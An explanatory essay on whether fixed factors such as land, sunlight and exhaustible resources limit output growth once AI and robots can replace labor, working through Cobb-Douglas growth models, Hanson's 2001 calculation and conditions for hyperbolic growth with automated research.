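# Fixed factors in models of automated growth: do land, energy and natural resources cap output once labor can be built?

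## What is a fixed factor, and why does automating labor make it important?

A fixed factor is an input to production whose quantity investment cannot increase. Land area is the standard example, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth each year is another. Machines and buildings are accumulable inputs, meaning that a society can have more of them later by investing part of its output now. Modern growth models treat human labor more like land than like machines, because a country cannot get more workers simply by investing in them. Under full automation, machines could do every task that human labor does in production, so investment could expand the workforce too. Land, energy and minerals would be the inputs it still could not expand. Economists disagree about whether, and how soon, those inputs would limit output.

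Economists worried about land long before they worried about AI. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when population grows on a fixed quantity of land, each worker has less land and so produces less. Better technology would help only for a while, because the population would grow in response. The law of diminishing returns came later, in 1813-15 according to Cannan's *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15*, though some readers mistakenly credit it to Malthus's essay. David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, published in 1817, defined rent as what the landlord receives for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". Malthus's forecast failed. Macmillan's *What About Natural Resources?*, part of an economics textbook, says that technology, capital, education and newly opened farmland in the New World far outweighed any loss from crowding,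 but adds that many historians think Malthus described the centuries before him fairly well.

### Production functions and factor shares

A production function is a rule that gives the output $Y$ an economy gets from its inputs. Take capital $K$ and labor $L$ as the only inputs, and let the rule be

$$Y = K^{0.4}L^{0.6}.$$

An economy with 100 machines and 100 workers then produces 100 units. One more worker would add about 0.6 of a unit, which is the marginal product of labor. In a competitive market the wage settles there, because a firm that pays less loses workers to rivals and a firm that pays more lets workers go. The workers therefore earn 60 units in total, and the owners of the machines earn 40. An input's factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to its owners, so labor's share is 60%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026)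 gives the same figure for the United States today.

Doubling both inputs doubles output to 200, which economists call constant returns to scale. Doubling the machines alone raises output only to 132, of which workers still get 60%. Functions of this form, with each input raised to a constant power, are called Cobb-Douglas. Under constant returns, the exponents add up to one, and each exponent equals the share of output that goes to its input.

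The shares stay constant because of how firms substitute one input for another. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they do this when relative prices change. Suppose wages rise 10% relative to the rental price of machines. If firms respond by using about 10% less labor per machine, the elasticity is one, as in Cobb-Douglas, and labor's share doesn't change because the higher wage and the smaller quantity of labor offset each other. If firms use only 5% less labor per machine, the elasticity is 0.5 and labor's share rises. Inputs with an elasticity below one are called gross complements.

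Trammell and Korinek's (2023) survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, gives everyday examples. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of substitution of zero, since people buy them one to one whatever they cost. Food has a low elasticity, which is why people spent a larger part of their income on it when it was much scarcer. Factory goods replaced handmade goods easily, so spending on them grew as they became plentiful. Land could resemble any of these. The difference matters because a fixed input that is a gross complement to all the others eventually caps output unless technology gets more from each unit of it.

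### The replication argument

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, illustrates the physical argument for constant returns to scale with a computer factory. If a company builds an identical factory across the street and fills it with equivalent workers and materials, the second factory should make as many computers as the first, doubling production. Nobody has to invent the computer again because its design is nonrival, meaning any number of factories can use it at once. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, concluded that if doubling the physical inputs doubles output, then doubling them and also improving the designs must more than double it.

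However, the factory across the street needs its own plot of land, which a single firm can buy from a neighbor but the world as a whole cannot. Romer called this objection a "red herring", and it was for his purpose, which was to show that perfectly competitive markets cannot pay every input, including ideas, its marginal product. His argument only requires that a single activity could double by taking land from another. The objection does hold for the growth of the entire economy, because there is no other activity left to take land from.

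Suppose land enters a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.05, and everything except land doubles. Output rises by a factor of $2^{0.95}$, or 1.93, rather than 2, because twice as much activity is crowded onto the same land. If land's exponent is one third, the factor is $2^{2/3}$, or 1.59. After ten doublings, everything except land has grown 1,024-fold, while output has grown 724-fold in the first economy and 102-fold in the second. Landowners in each economy receive the same share of output as before, so their total rent also rises 724-fold or 102-fold.

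These results depend almost entirely on the exponent, which in a Cobb-Douglas model equals the fixed share, the combined factor share of all fixed factors. Treating that share as constant over a thousandfold expansion is a strong assumption.

### Why investment could not expand labor, and how machines change that

Most twentieth-century growth models left out land and treated labor as the limiting factor. Robert Solow showed in 1956 that capital alone cannot sustain growth in such a model, because each addition of capital raises output by less than the last. In the economy with 100 workers, the first extra hundred machines add 32 units of output, the next hundred add 23 and the hundred after that add 19.

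Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, counts an input as accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Labor plausibly met that definition for most of the last 10,000 years, because more output meant more food and more food meant more people. This stopped being true in the richer countries around 1880. Fertility fell as incomes rose, and extra output made people richer and better educated but not more numerous. Whether economists treat labor as accumulable is also partly a matter of convention. Groth (2015), in *Lecture notes in Economic Growth*, remarks that outside a slave society they do not usually treat the reproduction of workers as part of the economic sphere, although it obviously depends on economic conditions.

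Machines that replace workers would restore the old link through investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls them "artificial labour". They do workers' tasks, but investors can reproduce, accumulate and own them like capital. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model (*Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, 2023), the stock of workers, human or digital, grows each year by the amount of investment in AI divided by the cost of a system that does one person's work, minus depreciation. They estimate that cost at about 15,000 dollars in hardware and electricity, assuming that a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. At that cost, an economy that saves a fifth of its output would grow by 30% a year without any technical progress.

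That figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the high end of the estimates they cite, such growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used. They also left out the cost of robot bodies, though they expected hardware to keep getting cheaper, which would make such growth more likely. This model also has no land, so nothing in it would slow the expansion later on.

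Land can be added back to the model with, for example, an exponent of 0.05, alongside 0.35 for capital and 0.60 for labor. If investment can expand only capital, doubling the capital stock raises output by a factor of 1.27, and output falls short of doubling mostly because labor is fixed. Under full automation, investment can double both machines and labor, which raises output by a factor of 1.93. Land is then the only factor that keeps output from doubling, and it holds output back much less than labor did. As in Malthus's model, labor multiplies as output grows, while the quantity of land stays fixed.

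### Land, sunlight, oil and power plants

Discussions of AI and growth often group very different kinds of scarcity. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), for instance, lists land, location, energy connections, human attention and specialized computing capacity as being in "fixed or slowly adjusting supply". This grouping is adequate for some questions about prices but not for questions about long-run growth.

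Land area is a fixed stock. Using land this year does not reduce the total next year, so an economy with no empty land left can at least maintain its present size.

Sunlight is a fixed flow, so it limits how much energy people can capture per year. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long growing energy demand would take to deplete the Earth's energy resources, in which they include both solar energy and the deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for nuclear fusion. The deuterium would eventually run out, but when demand reaches the solar flow, energy use has to stop growing and can then continue at that level for as long as the sun shines. Their main result applies to both cases: the time to the limit is inversely proportional to the growth rate. A thousandfold increase in energy use takes about 234 years at 3% a year and 49 years at 15%, the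 rate to which they think AI could push the growth of electricity demand.

Oil and ore are exhaustible, so whatever people extract today cannot be extracted later. Groth (2007) points out that Malthus and Ricardo had mainly land in mind, and that if production also depends on an exhaustible resource, the long-run prospect may be worse than stagnation. Wellschmied (2024), in *Non-renewable resources*, shows that in a Cobb-Douglas economy, a higher depletion rate slows growth in output per person just as faster population growth does. If the resource has an exponent of 0.05 and the economy uses up 2% of what remains each year, the resource supply falls by 2% a year, which directly takes 0.1 percentage points off growth. This effect is small, but a larger exponent or faster extraction would increase it.

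In *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change, and Endogenous Growth*, Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019) assemble data on 65 resources going back to 1700 and describe real prices that fluctuate strongly around flat or declining trends. The simplest theory of exhaustible stocks implies instead that prices rise at the rate of interest while extraction declines. The price data are decent evidence that resources have not become scarcer so far, at the growth rates of the past three centuries.

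Investment can add power plants, electricity grids and chip factories, though only slowly, so they are not fixed factors. Korinek and colleagues treat capital in general this way. In the long run more machines can always be built, but between now and 2030 supply adjusts slowly, and part of the gain from AI goes to the owners of existing capital as a higher return. Such a shortage can depress growth for years and then disappear. Even a fixed stock of computing hardware does not necessarily earn a lasting rent from its scarcity. In the model of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, it does so only while there is a binding limit on throughput, the rate at which the hardware gets work done.

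### Explosive growth and the possible verdicts

Much of the dispute over fixed factors is about whether growth could become explosive, which Davidson defines as world output growing more than 30% a year, about ten times the modern rate. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth, and in less than three at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu add that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a recovery from a disaster does not count. Even in the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches only 15%.

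Hyperbolic growth is a separate, mathematical notion in which the growth rate rises with output and the model's output becomes infinite at a finite date. A real economy could not follow such a path to its end, but its growth rate could pass 30% on the way.

Fixed factors might stop growth, slow it, or bind too late to matter. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek discuss all three possibilities. A resource in fixed supply eventually halts growth if it is a gross complement to the other inputs. With Cobb-Douglas production, it only slows growth, as long as technology keeps improving. They judge a hard resource limit unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise predicts that natural resources will constrain an AI-driven expansion only at a late stage.

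Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop output from growing, but they think the real issue is when. If so, the verdicts can all be true of the same economy at different dates. Ten years of 30% growth multiply output almost fourteenfold, so an economy whose ceiling is a hundred times its present output could grow explosively for a decade and still have most of its room to grow left.

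## How fast can a fully automated economy grow if land is fixed?

Suppose machines can do all the work and land is the only input that investment cannot expand. Long-run growth then depends on how fast technology improves and how large land's share of income is. Trammell and Korinek work this out for the Cobb-Douglas case, taking the rate of technical progress as given. They chose Cobb-Douglas as a middle case between a hard resource limit and no drag on growth.

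Let $K$ be the stock of machines, including those that do human work, $W$ the quantity of land, $A$ the level of technology and $\phi$ the fixed share. Output is then

$$Y = A\,K^{1-\phi}\,W^{\phi}.$$

People may still work, but as machines multiply, human labor becomes a negligible part of the total, so it drops out of the formula. Each year the economy invests a fraction $s$ of its output, and a fraction $d$ of its machines wears out. The capital stock therefore grows at the rate

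$$g_K = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - d.$$

This is Solow's model again, with land where labor used to be.

### Growth without technical progress

As capital accumulates, each machine has less land to work with, so output per unit of capital falls. With a fixed-factor share of 5%, a hundredfold increase in capital lowers output per unit of capital by only about 21%, which 23 years of technical progress at 1% a year would offset. With a share of one third, the same increase in capital lowers it by 78%.

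If technology never improves, even slowly falling returns eventually stop growth. Take an economy that saves 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. It stops growing when output per unit of capital falls to 0.2, because replacing worn-out capital then uses up everything it saves. If its capital is worth three years of output at the moment of automation, output per unit of capital starts at one third and has to fall by 40% before growth stops. With a fixed share of one third, that happens after output has grown 2.8-fold. With a fixed share of 5%, output first grows about 16,000-fold. Growth in that case starts at 3.2% a year and is still 2.1% a century later.

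The figure of 16,000 is too sensitive to the model's inputs to serve as a forecast of how large a real economy could become. At a fixed share of 5%, the plateau rises with the 19th power of the saving rate and the 20th power of the technology level. Doubling the saving rate raises it about half a millionfold, and a 10% improvement in technology raises it 6.7-fold. Physical limits that the model leaves out would very likely constrain output long before it reached the plateau.

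### The long-run growth rate

Now let technology improve at a constant rate $g_A$. Output grows at

$$g_Y = g_A + (1-\phi)\,g_K.$$

In the long run, capital and output must grow at the same rate. If capital grew more slowly than output, the output-capital ratio would rise and investment would speed capital up. If capital grew faster, the ratio would fall and slow it down. Setting the two rates equal gives

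$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{\phi}.$$

The division by $\phi$ reflects repeated rounds of investment. At a fixed share of 5%, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% at first. Saving a constant fraction of the larger output eventually raises the capital stock by 1%, which adds another 0.95% to output. The capital built from that adds another 0.90%, and so on, for a total of 20%. If the fixed share is one third, each round is two thirds as large as the one before, and the total is 3%.

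The same reasoning applies before automation, when investment can expand only capital. With an exponent of one third on capital and a constant population, technical progress of 1% a year produces long-run growth of 1.5%. The table compares this with growth after automation. Its last column shows how much output would rise if technology did not improve, using the saving, depreciation and starting values from the example above.

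| Fixed share | Long-run growth with technology improving 1% a year | Multiple of the 1.5% before automation | Plateau without technical progress, as a multiple of starting output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 20% | 13 | 16,400 |
| 10% | 10% | 6.7 | 99 |
| 20% | 5% | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| One third | 3% | 2 | 2.8 |

Automation raises the long-run growth rate in every row because it makes labor an input that investment can expand. At a fixed share of 5%, the total exponent on such accumulable inputs rises from one third to 0.95, and Trammell and Korinek describe the resulting increase in growth as more than an order of magnitude.

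Small errors in the fixed share or the rate of technical progress change the long-run growth rate a lot. If the fixed share is 4% instead of 5%, the long-run rate is 25%. The assumed 1% a year for technical progress may also be somewhat low. Trammell and Korinek put the growth of labor-augmenting technology in developed countries at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Before automation, matching that would take technical progress of about 1.3% a year. If progress continued at the same rate after automation, the long-run growth rate would be 27% with a fixed share of 5%.

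Land also changes the kind of growth that is possible. Without any fixed factor, a fully automated economy grows exponentially just by building more machines, and improving technology makes its growth rate rise year after year. With land in the formula, building more machines leads only to a plateau, and steady technical progress produces steady exponential growth. Trammell and Korinek call this difference a technicality when the fixed share is close to zero, since the constant rate can then be as high as one likes. (If the rate of technical progress itself rises because machines also do the research, growth can accelerate despite the land.)

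### How long the approach takes

The saving rate does not appear in the long-run formula, but just after automation it matters much more than land, because capital grows at the saving rate times the output-capital ratio, minus depreciation. In the example, capital grows at 25% of one third, minus 5%, or 3.3% a year. Output grows at 4.2% a year, including 1 percentage point directly from technology. This is well above the 1.5% before automation but far below 20%.

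For growth to reach 20%, capital has to become much more productive. In the long run of this example, a unit of capital produces its own value in output every year, three times as much as at the start. Technology has to bring about the whole of that increase while the growing crowd of machines on the same land works against it. The speed of the process follows from the equations above. The capital-output ratio changes each year by

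$$\phi s - (g_A + \phi d)\,\frac{K}{Y},$$

so it closes 1.25% of its remaining gap a year, which is technology growth of 1% plus 5% of the depreciation rate. It covers half the distance from 3 to its long-run value of 1 in about 55 years.

The growth rate converges more slowly than the capital-output ratio because it depends on the inverse of that ratio, output per unit of capital. It is 7.7% after 50 years, 11.3% after 100 and still below 17% after 200, and it takes about 110 years to close half the gap to its long-run value. With a fixed share of one third, the capital-output ratio would close half its gap in 26 years, but the long-run growth rate would be 3%. The cases with the highest long-run growth rates therefore also take the longest to approach them.

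Growth can also start above its long-run rate and fall toward it. Machine workers might be so cheap that the output-capital ratio jumps to 1.5 at the moment of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 15,000 dollars per machine worker implies roughly that ratio, since they derived growth of about 30% a year from investment alone. With the other numbers unchanged, output grows at 32% in the first year and still grows at 25% fifty years later, on its way down to 20%. For the first decades, the price of a machine worker therefore affects growth far more than the fixed share does.

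The saving rate could also change. With an output-capital ratio of one third, an economy that saved only 10% of its output could not at first replace its worn-out machines. Trammell and Korinek discuss reasons why saving might rise or fall. People who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on returns from capital, so a shift of income from labor to capital might raise saving. Other economists study the case in which most capital belongs to retirees, who have little reason to save.

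### Hanson's 2001 calculation

So far technology has raised the productivity of all inputs together. If it improves only machines, automation makes a bigger difference to growth, because the improvement applies to a third of the inputs before automation and to nearly all of them afterwards. The 2023 version of Trammell and Korinek's survey includes a model of this kind, with equipment, labor and land. If the exponent on equipment is one third and that on land is 0.05, improving machines by 1% a year produces growth of 0.5% a year before robots replace workers and 19% a year afterwards.

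That model simplifies one that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2001 in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Hanson's production function has three inputs: labor with an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers with 0.02, and all other capital, including education, with 0.5. He assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 34.7% a year. Machines able to replace workers are too expensive to build at first. Eventually they become cheap enough, and from then on the price of machine labor falls as fast as the price of computers.

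The long-run growth rate before this change is

$$\frac{1\% + 0.25 \times 1.5\% + 0.02 \times 34.7\%}{1 - 0.5 - 0.02} = 4.3\%.$$

When machines replace workers, labor's 0.25 moves to the inputs whose price is falling, and the rate becomes

$$\frac{1\% + 0.27 \times 34.7\%}{1 - 0.5 - 0.27} = 45\%.$$

The world economy would double about every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

The 0.23 in the second denominator is the gap between 1 and the sum of Hanson's three exponents, 0.77. Hanson does not attribute it to land. He assumes that doubling all the inputs in his model multiplies output by $2^{0.77}$, or 1.71. A fixed factor with an exponent of 0.23 would have the same effect, so the second formula also divides by the fixed share. Growth theorists more often assume constant or increasing returns, so Hanson counts this gap among his reasons for thinking that he underestimated growth. In one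 variation he raises all three exponents by 20%, which shrinks the gap to 0.076, and lowers general technology growth to keep the growth rate before automation about the same. The economy then doubles in less than six months.

The 45% comes mostly from falling computer prices. If those prices stayed flat, the same formulas would give 2.9% growth before automation and 4.3% after it. If they halved every ten years instead of every two, growth would rise from 3.2% to 12.5%. Chip prices fell very quickly for decades, but the model applies that decline to everything a machine worker needs. A robot that lifts, drives or repairs things also needs motors and a frame, and there is no good reason to expect their prices to halve every two years. So 45% looks too high as a central estimate, even though the missing exponent is larger than the fixed shares that most of this debate is about.

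Hanson also calculates growth if customers still insist on humans for some jobs, perhaps because being served by a person carries status. If human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Labor that can't be automated slows growth in much the same way as land, except that the human population can still grow a little.

Both of his growth rates describe steady states. He assumes that firms can produce capital instantly and that it never wears out, so his figures include no delay like the century in the earlier example. But an economy that needed as much capital as the one in that example could not start growing at 45% a year, because if capital is worth three years of output, expanding it by 45% a year takes 135% of output. Capital would first have to become several times more productive, or machines much cheaper.

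In another version of the model, machines take over jobs one at a time, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. Hanson estimates that machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year over that period. To show that such speeds are not absurd, he cites his own projection from the history of world growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. This has not happened, which is evidence about the date but not about the formula, and Hanson had warned that the uncertainty was large.

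### Inputs that run out

Now suppose that the input with an exponent of 0.05 is oil instead of land. Because oil is exhaustible, extraction must eventually decline. If it falls at a rate $u$ each year and oil's exponent is $\gamma$, the fully automated economy grows in the long run at

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{\gamma} - u.$$

If technology improves by 1% a year and extraction falls by 2% a year, long-run growth is 18% a year, compared with 20% if extraction were constant. Before automation, the same decline would have reduced growth by only 0.15 percentage points. Automation enlarges the loss because lower output reduces investment, which now expands nearly every input. It enlarges the gain from technology for the same reason. If the economy needs both land and oil, with exponents of 0.05 each, the long-run rate is 9%.

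The decline rate is partly a matter of choice, since it equals the fraction of the remaining oil that people use each year. An economy that uses 1% instead of 2% starts out using half as much oil, which initially lowers its output by 3.4%, but its long-run growth rate is one percentage point higher. Groth (2007), in *A New-Growth Perspective on Non-Renewable Resources*, points out that, contrary to common sense, lasting fast growth requires slow extraction, although fast growth may require fast extraction for a while. Joseph Stiglitz, in a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979), calculates that a society with a standard (logarithmic) measure of well-being should use up a fraction of its remaining stock each year equal to the rate at which it discounts the future minus its population growth rate. He suggests about 3% a year, which would make the growth rate here 17%.

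This way of treating resources goes back to 1974 papers by Robert Solow, by Joseph Stiglitz, and by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal in a special issue of the *Review of Economic Studies*. Two years earlier, the Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth* had made dire predictions about resources running out. The economists asked what could keep consumption per person from falling even though resource use had to decline.

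Solow took the hardest case, with no technical progress, though he also assumed a constant population and capital that never wears out. He found that people in a Cobb-Douglas economy can keep consumption constant forever if and only if capital's exponent is larger than the resource's. Suppose they hold output constant and invest the same amount every year, so that capital grows linearly. More capital lets them make the same output with less of the resource, say oil. If the two exponents are equal, doubling capital halves the oil they need. Yearly oil use then shrinks roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum has no limit, so any finite deposit eventually runs out. If capital's exponent is larger, oil use shrinks faster and the total stays finite. With exponents of one third for capital and 0.05 for oil, doubling capital cuts the oil required by 99%. Solow added that in a competitive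 economy, the highest consumption that can last forever comes from investing exactly the income that the resource earns, a policy later known as Hartwick's rule.

Full automation raises capital's exponent to 0.95, which makes Solow's condition very easy to meet. But his result fails if machines wear out, as Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) emphasize. A growing stock of machines needs more and more replacements, which would eventually take more than all of output. Without technical progress, an economy that needs oil therefore does worse than one that needs only land, because its output never settles at a constant level. Setting $g_A$ to zero in the formula above shows that output eventually shrinks as fast as oil extraction.

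In Stiglitz (1974), *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, technical progress can keep consumption per person growing at a constant rate as long as the rate of progress exceeds the resource's exponent times the rate of population growth. With an exponent of 0.05 and technical progress of 1% a year, this condition holds if the population grows by less than 20% a year. The extraction rate does not enter the condition, because people can always choose one low enough. Automation does not change the condition, but it makes growth much faster when the condition holds.

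Dasgupta and Heal thought of technical progress as a single breakthrough at an unknown date, such as a lasting source of energy to replace fossil fuels. Such a breakthrough would move oil's exponent in the growth formula to capital, because investment can add power plants, and leave land and sunlight as the fixed factors. Five years later, in Smith's volume, Stiglitz reported what he called an informed consensus that technologies for practically unlimited energy at reasonable cost, including solar power, would arrive within a century.

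The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen attacked this whole approach in the same volume. He complained that economists' production functions often included land, even though using land takes nothing away from later generations, while using minerals does. He also rejected Stiglitz's decision to set aside the very long run, because he thought the problem of resources concerns the entire future. Stiglitz agreed that exponential growth cannot go on forever, so on that point they differed mainly about which period is worth studying.

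The Cobb-Douglas form itself is a more serious weakness, because it allows output per unit of a resource to rise without limit. In the oil example, output grows by 18% a year while extraction falls by 2%, so output per barrel has to rise by 20% a year. After a century, it would be almost 500 million times its starting level. In the land example, output per acre also has to keep rising. Groth advises treating such models as tools for thought experiments, valid at best for a limited period. He warns that if capital keeps growing relative to the resource, substituting one for the other may well become much harder at some point.

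## Does fixed land prevent explosive growth when research is automated too?

So far we have assumed that technology improves at a constant rate, however much research is done. But most new designs come from research, and machines could do that work too. A fully automated economy could use part of its growing output to do more research, which would raise output further. This feedback loop weakens as production crowds onto fixed land and as new ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates only if the loop is strong enough to overcome both effects.

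### The condition for hyperbolic growth

Suppose technology improves at the rate

$$g_A = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}},$$

where $R$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the returns to research. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is 3, a 1% improvement in technology makes further progress about 3% slower for the same effort.

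Production works as before, with $Y = A\,K^{1-\phi}\,W^{\phi}$ and a fixed share of $\phi$. In the long run capital grows in proportion to output, so $K$ can stand in for $Y$ on the left-hand side. Land is constant and drops out, which leaves $K \propto A\,K^{1-\phi}$, or

$$K \propto A^{1/\phi}.$$

This is the effect of repeated rounds of investment again: with a fixed share of 5%, technology that is 1% better eventually supports 20% more machines. If a constant fraction of the machines do research, research effort also grows by 20%. Replacing $R$ with $A^{1/\phi}$ in the research equation gives

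$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda/\phi\,-\,\beta}.$$

Technology therefore improves faster and faster if the exponent is positive, that is, if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} > \beta.$$

Growth is hyperbolic if the returns to research, divided by the fixed factor's share, exceed the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If the ratio is smaller, output still rises without a ceiling, but its growth rate declines toward zero. With no fixed factor, the ratio is infinite, so growth is hyperbolic however hard ideas become to find.

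Trammell and Korinek derive a slightly more general version, in which machines may do only part of the research. They conclude that natural resources will not prevent hyperbolic growth under full automation, as long as capital has a non-negligible share in research and the resource share stays near its present level, which they put below 5%.

The derivation takes one shortcut. Capital does not keep pace with output when growth is accelerating, because it takes time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu prove the result without assuming that it does. They write $d$ for the joint returns to all accumulable inputs, so that doubling those inputs multiplies output by $2^d$, and $r$ for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which could be called the net returns to research. Their condition for hyperbolic growth is

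$$r + d > 1.$$

If doubling every physical input, including land, doubles output, then $d = 1 - \phi$ and the condition becomes $r > \phi$. This is the inequality above with both sides multiplied by $\phi$ and divided by $\beta$.

Their proof also gives the speed of the acceleration. With a fixed share of 5%, net research returns of 0.32 and $\lambda = 1$, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 16% once growth is fast. Each doubling therefore takes about 14% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings take only about seven times as long as the first, so output in such a model becomes infinite at a finite date.

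### How large may the fixed share be?

The value of 0.32 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020), which compared productivity growth with research effort over about 80 years of US data and found that research effort grew much faster than technology. At net returns of 0.32, research effort has to grow by about 3.1% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. From this figure, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that hyperbolic growth requires joint returns of at least about 0.68 on the accumulable inputs, so the fixed share has to stay below about 32%.

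The table applies the condition to three fixed shares. It assumes $\lambda = 1$, so a 1% improvement in technology must raise research effort by at least 3.1% to keep progress from slowing. The last column uses net research returns of 0.1 instead, which raises the required increase to 10%.

| Fixed share | Extra research effort that a 1% improvement eventually supports | Growth if net research returns are 0.32 (3.1% needed) | Growth if net research returns are 0.1 (10% needed) |
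|---|---:|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Accelerates | Accelerates |
| 20% | 5% | Accelerates | Slows |
| 40% | 2.5% | Slows | Slows |

At a fixed share of 5%, the condition holds under either estimate. At 20% everything depends on the research estimate.

Acceleration can still take a long time. Suppose an economy has the same saving, depreciation and starting capital as in the earlier examples. Technology improves by 1% a year at first, and research then follows the equation above, with net returns of 0.32. With a fixed share of 5%, growth starts at 4.2% and reaches 30% after about 65 years. If technology had kept improving by 1% a year, growth would still have been below 10% at that point. With a fixed share of 20%, growth takes about 150 years to reach 30%, and with 40% it starts at 3% and declines. If net research returns are 0.1, growth takes more than two centuries to reach 30% even with a fixed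 share of 5%.

These dates also depend on $\lambda$, although the condition depends only on the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and co-authors could estimate the ratio but could not tell whether $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both high or both low. If both are lower than assumed here, growth accelerates more slowly.

Most other estimates of net research returns are higher than 0.32. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as more of the population has gone into research. Without that effect, they put net returns at about 0.6. The effect wouldn't apply to AI researchers, since a laboratory could run many copies of its best model. Erdil and Besiroglu elsewhere use values from two meta-analyses that together imply net returns of 1. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson, reworked the data of Bloom and co-authors for his own growth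 model and got a lower figure, equivalent to 0.25. None of these estimates comes close to changing the conclusion for a fixed share of 5%.

Returns to research can be far higher in single industries. Semiconductor efficiency has improved about five times as fast as the industry's research workforce has grown, which implies net returns of about 5, but only if chipmakers gained nothing from advances made elsewhere. An economy whose growth depended mainly on better chips could accelerate with almost any fixed share. But as with Hanson's computer prices, chips are only part of what the economy would need.

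Where the land is needed also matters. If research simply buys a constant fraction of output, the limit on the fixed share is 32%. Davidson examines a version in which research itself needs land, because laboratories and data centers get crowded too. If land has the same exponent in research as in production, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\phi)}{\phi} > \beta,$$

and the limit falls to about 24%. A fixed share of 20% would still pass, though only just.

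Automating research alone is also unlikely to be enough for explosive growth under this condition. If machines did all the research but people still did the production work, labor would remain a fixed factor. Adding its exponent of 0.60 to land's 0.05 would give a fixed share of 65%, about twice the limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the requirement of 0.68 easy to meet, because empirical studies put today's returns to scale well above it. But such estimates usually come from firms or industries, which can buy land from others just as the computer factory could, so they are weak evidence about the world as a whole. The fixed share is better evidence, at least while land is as scarce as it is now.

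### Kremer's model of the past

Growth has apparently accelerated on fixed land before. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer modeled an economy in which people, not machines, were the input that grew with output. As in Malthus's theory, population rose until income per person fell back to subsistence. But more people also had more ideas, and the better technology that resulted let the same land feed an even larger population.

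The algebra is the same as for the automated economy, with population $P$ in place of machines. Income per person is constant, so $P$ is proportional to $Y = A\,P^{1-\phi}\,W^{\phi}$, which gives $P \propto A^{1/\phi}$. If the rate of progress depends on population and technology through the research equation above, growth accelerates under the same condition, $\lambda/\phi > \beta$. In this model, diminishing returns to land keep people poor, as Malthus argued, but they do not prevent population growth from accelerating.

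Land was much more important in farming societies than it is today. Davidson reports that Kremer took one third as a high estimate of land's share, based on sharecropping contracts, in which tenants pay the landowner part of the harvest. A 1% improvement in technology would then support 3% more people, slightly less than the 3.1% needed if research had the returns that Bloom and co-authors found in the modern United States. So if growth did accelerate as Kremer described, either land's share was lower than a third or research had better returns than it has now. The second is plausible, because the parameters Charles Jones chose for a 2001 model to match the past 10,000 years imply net research returns of about 2 if $\lambda = 1$.

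Kremer also offered evidence that does not depend on estimates of ancient output. About 10,000 years ago, Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island had lost contact with one another, and their populations differed greatly. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in other ways. Davidson notes that Eurasia, for example, may have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could by itself explain why farming started earlier in Eurasia.

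### How reliable are the long-run data?

In the data series that Roodman compiled, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Roodman (2020) fitted a model with hyperbolic growth to this series, and the model's median forecast for the first year of explosive growth was 2043.

The figures before about 1500 are very uncertain. When Roodman moved all the data points to the top or bottom of their uncertainty ranges, the median date changed by less than five years. This is only limited reassurance, because growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is now, and a model built to accelerate will extrapolate that difference into the future whatever happened in between. Davidson concedes that the true growth rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. In that case Kremer's mechanism would lose most of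 its support from the data.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found little sign of growth accelerating smoothly before the industrial era and considered the pre-industrial data highly unreliable. He proposed a single, slow step up in growth between about 1500 and 1900. According to Davidson, most papers on very long-run growth also emphasize a structural change around the Industrial Revolution.

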